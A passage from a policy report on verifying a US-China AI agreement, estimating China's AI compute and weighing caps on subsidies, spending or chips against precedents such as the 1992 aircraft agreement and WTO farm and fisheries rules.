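Outside estimates are higher. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates under the title *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. One analyst added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and estimated use of Western clouds. Another, without seeing that result, estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for what they do.

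| Estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Official figure, June 2025 | About 0.8 million |
| Epoch AI, legal imports and domestic chips, end of 2025 | About 1.2 million |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | About 1.9 million (1.5 to 2.8 million) |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | About 2.7 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | About 2.8 million |

ChinaTalk's two numbers agree, which is encouraging, but the analyst who estimated demand admits to a lot of guessing and says both numbers could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The supply figure also includes computers outside China. The official figure is half a year older than Epoch AI's, and a government has no reason to count smuggled chips in its total.

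Estimates of China's share of the world total vary for similar reasons. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI later found, using customs records, that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. Axios (2026) reports a much narrower gap, with the United States at 42 per cent of installed capacity and China at half that, but its figures cover data centres of every kind. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated their data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned clusters, because they had too little information.

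Rented foreign computers may be the biggest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents are available to Chinese companies. The upper figure is a ceiling on what they could rent, so it shouldn't be included in a total. But even the lower figure is more than half of the computing power Epoch AI thinks China acquired legally. Chinese records of land, electricity and state loans for data centres would miss all of this rented computing power, as would satellite images of sites in China. The rent would appear in a company's accounts, but as an operating cost.

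### How large a hidden programme would have to be

Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. If chips make up half to two-thirds of the cost, a hidden site with 10,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 250 to 400 million dollars. Published estimates of Chinese AI investment in 2025 differ by 58 billion dollars, so nobody could find such a site in a national total. A hidden programme would need roughly 1.5 to 2.4 million Huawei chips to exceed that difference, but Huawei made 800,000 that year.

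Chip counts do better, although they could still miss a large programme. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. A hidden Chinese programme as large as OpenAI at the end of 2024 would have used about a fifth of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which is within the uncertainty about smuggled chips. One as large as OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have used nearly all of it, causing a shortage that Alibaba and ByteDance would have noticed.

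Power use and satellite images could reveal the smaller of the two. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, 386,000 H100-equivalents need about 810 megawatts for the servers, nearly five times what Horinger uses now. That load would be hard to hide on one campus and much easier to hide across forty 20-megawatt sites, though training one model across them would be harder.

A fixed threshold also gets less useful every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, so a programme that would have looked large in 2025 may look negligible by 2028.

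Spending gives the best estimate of computing power for a single company whose books are open. Suppose a developer has spent 10 billion yuan on data centres with Ascend 950DTs. At the same prices, and with the same 50 to 65 per cent of spending going on chips, that buys between about 37,000 and 60,000 chips. The developer could own 60,000 and declare 37,000 without contradicting its spending, so it could hide up to 23,000 chips. If invoices show that it paid 120,000 yuan per chip, the range narrows to between 42,000 and 54,000, and it could hide about 12,500. If the invoices also show how much of the 10 billion went on chips, dividing that amount by the price gives the number of chips.

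## Using subsidy estimates in an international agreement

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and several chief executives backed a slowdown in September. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a newsletter article, argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without having to trust each other.

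The two countries would first have to choose what to limit. Trade methods could help with a cap on state support for AI, on total AI spending, or on computing power, which inspectors would check against financial records.

### What an agreement could cap

The hypothetical Chinese programme used earlier has 20 billion yuan of loans from state banks, 10 billion yuan of shares bought by state funds, and 30 to 60 billion yuan from private investors. Even if inspectors had seen every contract for the state loans and share purchases, their estimates could vary widely depending on what the agreement requires them to measure.

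| Quantity | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy amount per year | 120 million yuan | 1.7 billion yuan | 14 |
| Gross state funding | 30 billion yuan | 30 billion yuan | 1 |
| Total spending | 60 billion yuan | 90 billion yuan | 1.5 |
| Chips, worked out from spending | 200,000 | 731,000 | 3.7 |

The lowest subsidy estimate comes from assuming a 3.2 per cent benchmark interest rate for the loans and a fair price for the shares. The highest comes from assuming a 7 per cent benchmark rate and treating the share purchase as a grant spread over 12 years.

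A cap on state support should apply to gross state funding, partly because a government could get around a cap on the subsidy amount by lending far more on market terms. Gross funding figures can also be wrong, mostly because it can be unclear what the money was for. If a state bank lends 10 billion yuan to a telecom operator, the AI share could be all of it or none, depending on whether the operator builds data centres or phone masts. Each government would have to report its own figures, and the other side could compare them with bond documents, company accounts and procurement notices.

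A cap on state support would barely affect the United States, where federal AI contracts come to less than 1 per cent of what the big technology companies spend. Bank of America forecast that the Chinese government would spend up to 400 billion yuan, or nearly 60 billion dollars, on AI in 2025. A cap of 50 billion dollars a year could therefore force China to cut back while American companies carried on as before. It might settle a trade dispute, but China would have little reason to accept it as a way of slowing AI.

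A cap on total spending would cover private money too. Auditors and securities regulators already check the accounts of listed companies, but someone would have to check those of unlisted companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as AI spending, which the published estimates for China define in very different ways.

Even a perfect count of spending would be a poor guide to computing power, because Nvidia's chips do much more computation per dollar than Huawei's. Equal spending caps would therefore favour whoever could buy from Nvidia. Chips also improve, so the parties would have to keep lowering the caps.

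Cheap supplies would distort a spending cap further, and here the subsidy amount is useful. Suppose a developer may spend 12 billion yuan on chips, and a state-owned chipmaker sells it chips worth 120,000 yuan for 60,000. The developer can buy 200,000 chips instead of 100,000 without breaking the cap. The parties could close this gap by counting supplies at their market price:

adjusted spending = money spent + subsidy on supplies = 12 billion + (200,000 × 60,000) = 24 billion yuan

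Unfortunately, the calculation needs a market price for Chinese AI chips, which is one of the hardest benchmarks to find.

A cap on computing power avoids most of these problems. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could verify a limit on the chips someone owns without knowing what the chips are doing. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would look for undeclared ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a version that needs no new technology. Owners register their chips and the chips' locations, inspectors count a random sample, and cameras monitor whether chips leave the building.

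Financial records could then serve as a check on the declarations. Converting money into chips can go wrong by a factor of three or more, so the check should ask only for the smallest number of chips that the spending could explain:

fewest chips bought = money spent on chips ÷ highest plausible price

Suppose a developer declares 40,000 chips, and its accounts show that it spent 8 billion yuan on them. At 150,000 yuan each, the highest plausible price, it must have bought at least 53,000, so at least 13,000 are missing from the declaration. If the accounts show 5 billion yuan, the minimum is 33,000 and the declaration passes, although the developer could own 62,500 chips if they cost 80,000 yuan each. The check can therefore expose a large lie, but a declaration that passes may still be false.

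### The 1992 aircraft agreement

States have agreed to limit support before. In the 1980s the United States objected to European loans to Airbus, while Europe objected to the help American aircraft makers got from NASA and military research. In July 1992 the two sides signed the *Agreement on Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*, which limited both kinds of support. Airbus' *EU US Agreement on Large Civil Aircraft 1992* (2021), a fact sheet from an interested party, calls the agreement's limits much stricter than the WTO's rules.

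Governments could give direct support for at most 33 per cent of the cost of developing a new aircraft, and they promised not to give any new direct support for production. They had to charge interest of at least their own cost of borrowing on the first 25 per cent of the development cost, and at least one percentage point more on the remaining 8 per cent. For an aircraft that cost 12 billion dollars to develop, they could provide 3 billion at the lower minimum rate and 960 million at the higher one.

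The manufacturer had to repay the governments within 17 years, through a royalty on each aircraft. It had to make only 20 per cent of the payments by the time it had delivered 40 per cent of the aircraft it forecast. If it forecast 1,000 sales and delivered only 400, the governments might get back a fifth of what it owed them.

The agreement limited gross state funding, so the parties did not have to agree on a market interest rate. A loan at the government's cost of borrowing could comply with the agreement and still be a subsidy under trade law, because a commercial lender would have charged more.

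The limit on indirect support applied to its benefit, so the gains from government-funded research in any year could not exceed 3 per cent of the civil aircraft industry's turnover, or 4 per cent of a single firm's. The negotiators defined a gain as an "identifiable reduction in costs" of large civil aircraft. Suppose a government spends 1.5 billion dollars on research and the industry's turnover is 30 billion, so the limit is 900 million. The government has broken the limit if all the research spending counts as a gain, but the gain is zero if only proven savings count and the company can't trace any.

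Something very similar happened in the first year. GAO's *International Trade* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the European side estimated in March 1993 that the United States might have exceeded its limit. In July the United States reported no identifiable benefits. Each side used its own method, and the Americans said the agreement's text supported theirs. Europe later accused Washington of making a mockery of the deal by declaring no indirect aid, according to European Voice, a Brussels newspaper.

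The two sides checked compliance by exchanging information and meeting at least twice a year. When a government committed money to a new aircraft, it had to report the amount, the share of development costs, the expected return, the repayment period and the sales forecast. Governments shared information about actual payments much later, at the first regular meeting held at least twelve months after the end of the year concerned. A payment made in January 1993 might not be reported until 1995, and an AI developer could train several models in that time.

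The agreement also exempted old loans as long as governments didn't soften the terms, but GAO found that the United States had never received those terms and so could not tell whether they had changed. Either side could also withhold information on grounds of essential security. The agreement's limits did not cover share purchases, although governments had to report them. An AI agreement that exempted share purchases in the same way would leave out the main way Chinese funds support young developers.

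The parties had no court or arbitrator to turn to. The aviation magazine FlightGlobal blames the agreement's troubles on the lack of enforcement and the vague definition of indirect support. It also reported that the US government no longer thought the agreement adequate once Airbus was winning as many orders as Boeing and the Pentagon had cut its aerospace research. In 2004 the United States ended the agreement and complained to the WTO about Airbus, and the European Commission brought its own complaint about Boeing. According to the US Commerce Department's Office of Trade Agreements Negotiations and Compliance, the Commission also argued that the agreement required a year's notice, which the United States disputed.

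The agreement still lasted twelve years. In 1994, GAO listed ongoing disputes over indirect support and the meaning of "production support", but none over the 33 per cent limit. Governments seem to accept a limit on money paid out more easily than a limit on an estimated gain.

### Export credits, farm support and fishing

Governments also lend to foreign buyers of their exports, and they could easily undercut one another on loan terms. To prevent this, a group of mostly rich countries has followed common rules since 1978, now in the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026). The Arrangement sets a minimum interest rate for each currency, based on government bond yields plus a margin. If the bond yield is 3.5 per cent and the margin is one percentage point, no government may lend at a fixed rate below 4.5 per cent. Lenders must also charge a minimum premium for the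 risk that the buyer won't repay.

The Arrangement's participants fixed the formula in advance, so they don't have to argue about the benchmark for each loan, unlike the economists who dispute China's prime rate, who have no such formula. But the Arrangement would be a poor model for limiting computing power because it limits the terms of loans and not their total. A government could lend 100 billion dollars at the minimum rate and still comply.

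The Arrangement's procedures are more useful. A lender planning certain unusually generous deals must tell the others at least ten days before committing, and they may offer the same terms, so a government gains little by undercutting its rivals. OECD staff monitor the Arrangement, but it isn't a formal OECD act, and any participant can leave with 180 days' notice. It is enforced mainly through the SCM Agreement, which doesn't treat export credits that follow the Arrangement's interest rate rules as prohibited subsidies.

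Most of the problems with the OECD Arrangement on export credits come from lending its rules don't cover. China, one of the largest export lenders, never joined. Talks with China and other countries on wider rules began in 2012 and stopped in 2020. The OECD's *Export credits* page gives totals for lending under the Arrangement, which leave out non-participants and programmes outside its rules. The Arrangement also sets no minimum for floating interest rates. An AI agreement without China or the United States would have a similar but more serious gap.

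The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture, in force since 1995, comes closest to capping state support. It limits farm subsidies that distort trade and exempts others, such as research and income payments that don't depend on what a farmer grows. *Agriculture Subsidies* (Nedumpara, Janardhan and Bhattacharya, 2021) cites a count of 32 members with a positive ceiling and 103 with none. Members without one may still give small amounts, up to 8.5 per cent of the value of each crop in China's case.

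When a government supports farmers by guaranteeing a minimum price, the agreement measures the support as

support = (guaranteed price − fixed reference price) × eligible production

The reference price comes from a period decades ago. This stops governments from arguing about today's world price, but it makes the result less accurate as world prices change. Suppose China guarantees 2,400 yuan a tonne, the fixed reference price is 1,600, and the world price today is 2,300. If 20 million tonnes are eligible, the measured support is 16 billion yuan, but it would be only 2 billion if measured against today's world price.

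Eligible production can matter even more. If the state buys 20 million tonnes but the provinces in the scheme grow 100 million, the support is 16 billion yuan if only the purchases count and 80 billion if everything those provinces grow counts. With a national crop worth 288 billion, China's limit would be about 24 billion, so it would comply under the first definition but not the second.

The United States challenged Chinese support for wheat and rice at the WTO. The parties had agreed on the formula for calculating support decades earlier, but they disagreed about how to count eligible production, one of its terms. China argued that the figures in its entry documents fixed the method, including how to count that production. In 2019 a panel rejected that argument and found that China had exceeded its limits from 2012 to 2015.

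Outside such disputes, governments check one another by reading reports and asking questions in a committee. Canada questioned Norway about a payment for each dairy cow, which shrinks as a herd grows beyond 23 cows and stops above 50. Norway had reported the payment as support that limits production, a category exempt from the ceilings. China used the same category for cotton payments from 2017 to 2019, although Nedumpara and colleagues found no explicit limit on production in the scheme. Ceilings give governments a reason to classify support as exempt, so if an AI agreement exempted basic research or defence, they would probably report much of their AI support under those categories.

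The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect in September 2025, sets no ceiling on the amount of subsidies. It bans subsidies to boats that fish illegally, to fishing of overfished stocks, and to fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. An investigator only has to show that a boat got a subsidy and that one of these bans applies, so the exact size of the subsidy matters much less.

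An AI agreement could ban state support for any data centre that its owner hasn't declared. A state loan to an undeclared site would then be a violation whether it was worth 60 million yuan a year to the operator or 440 million, though inspectors would still have to find the site.

Members check compliance with the WTO fisheries agreement mainly through the subsidy reports required by the SCM Agreement, which more than two-thirds of WTO members failed to file in 2025. Members must name the boats that benefit, but only "to the extent possible". India, which has one of the world's largest fishing fleets, had not joined when the fisheries agreement took effect. The agreement will lapse in 2029 unless governments adopt broader rules or decide to keep it. It is too new to say whether members will detect violations through the reports.

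### Financial evidence in AI verification plans

Two reports from 2025 consider what a verifier of an AI agreement needs to know. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that states may agree only to rules they can check. Baker and colleagues describe how the checking could work. The table shows their scores for the six resources that a verifier might track, with a row added for money.

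| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical size |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Skilled staff | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water | No | Varies |
| Money | No | None |

A resource is easier to monitor if it is specialised, because inspectors can leave unrelated businesses alone, and if it is bulky, because it is hard to hide. Money is neither, so it is harder to monitor than water, which is at least bulky. To be sure of finding every yuan spent on AI, inspectors would also have to examine the accounts of hospitals and shoe factories.

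However, the scores rate each resource as the main thing to count, and a cross-check doesn't have to meet the same standard. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that owners used their chips as they declared, that those uses obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that nobody has hidden chips. Financial records are almost useless for the first two, since a chip costs the same whether it trains a permitted model or a forbidden one. Cloud bills could help a little with the third, and financial records could help most with the search for hidden chips.

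Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each able to cover all four tasks by itself. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues place "financial audits" outside these layers, among 15 supplementary methods they consider too narrow or too easy to evade. They note that a company could forge its documents, but that this is harder when its employees can report it.

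That suggests two places for financial evidence. One is inside the intelligence layer. Scher and Thiergart list financial intelligence on purchases of chips, raw materials and data centre parts, and rate it as highly feasible within a year, meaning that it faces no big technical obstacle if political will is strong. The method could still miss a state prepared to spend billions on cheating, which is the opponent they have in mind.

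Financial evidence could also come from whistleblowers. A secret data centre needs loan officers, accountants and suppliers as well as engineers, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs, which would weaken every method that relies on staff. Somebody would still have to pay for the chips, so people who handle the money might become more valuable as witnesses.

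Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that governments could require banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware and compare the flags with customs records. They cite the American system for reporting suspicious transactions, in which one bank's report in the early 2010s exposed a bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than 100 million dollars. They also note that buyers could use shell companies to avoid detection.

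A bigger difficulty with the comparison is that the American system works because the government receiving the reports wants to catch the culprit. If the Chinese state were hiding a data centre, a Chinese bank would report the purchase to the same government that had ordered it. Foreign banks would see only payments that crossed a border, for example for Korean memory or smuggled Nvidia chips. A state that made its own chips and paid for them through its own banks might leave no financial trace abroad. Financial intelligence would therefore work better against a country that imports its chips.

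Financial evidence will usually be suggestive at best, so the parties need to know how to respond to a suspicious gap. Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps for ambiguous findings. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then concentrate on the suspect company, then demand more intrusive checks, and in an extreme case ask for the company's chips to be switched off while they investigate. A developer whose accounts imply 13,000 missing chips might have an innocent explanation, such as a prepayment for next year's delivery, and could settle the matter by showing the contract.

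### Objections and replies

Rivals will dispute any benchmark that makes them look bad. China and the United States have argued about Chinese interest rates and steel prices for two decades, and an AI agreement would add to these disputes. The parties could fix the formula in advance, as the export credit lenders did, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. Or they could avoid benchmarks by limiting the sums paid or the number of chips. Such limits are better wherever the agreement allows them, since the farm support dispute shows that even a fixed formula can leave a lot of room for argument.

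Companies will say that their accounts contain secrets. Invoices show what a developer paid for its chips and who supplied them, which competitors would want to know. The 1992 aircraft agreement obliged each government to keep the other's information confidential and not to use it in trade disputes. That reassures a company only if it trusts a foreign government to keep the promise. Baker and colleagues favour tests that reveal only a pass or a fail. An auditor acceptable to both sides could apply the fewest-chips formula to the invoices and report only whether the declaration passed. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, similarly argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The arithmetic for this test is trivial, but it is difficult to make sure that the auditor sees all the invoices.

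States may refuse to disclose their subsidies at all. Few report them now, even when a treaty requires it. Biffi, Kucheriava and Singh write in *Subsidies and Future PTAs* that by October 2022 only 38 WTO members had reported their subsidies for that round, and another 10 had said they had none. They think smaller trade agreements are a better place for strict reporting rules. Disclosure would be even harder to secure for military AI, because the United States and China would both want an exemption like the one for essential security in 1992.

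Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an AI agreement could do the same. Trade law has a similar rule, which lets investigators rely on "facts available" when a firm withholds information, but the firm risks only a higher duty. A state that refused an arms inspector would risk the whole agreement, including the limits on its rival. That threat deters refusal only if the rival is willing to carry it out, and it won't deter a state that has already decided to leave.

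It is also unclear who would settle a dispute. The WTO can't reliably do it while its Appellate Body has no members. The United States blocked new appointments partly because it thought the judges had gone beyond the treaties, including in their ruling on public bodies. WTO panels still hear cases, but a losing government can keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, as the United States did this year in a case over its tax credits.

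In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, in which arbitrators hear appeals between them. The United States did not join. A dispute between Europe and China about support for data centres could therefore reach a final ruling, while one between the United States and China could stall on appeal.

An AI agreement would not have to rely on trade tribunals, because its parties could name their own arbitrators. Trade subsidy rules don't suit the task either, since they cover goods and measure the firm's gain. Nuclear inspection also works without a court that can force states to comply. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide for AI. The agency checks what states declare and mostly leaves punishment to other states.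 An AI inspectorate could work the same way, for example by reporting that a developer had 53,000 chips when it had declared 40,000.

The governments would then have to decide how to respond. They could impose sanctions, tighten export controls, or start building again. In the aircraft case, the United States left the agreement, and the two sides fought at the WTO until a truce in 2021. A government that left an AI agreement could begin ordering more chips the same day.
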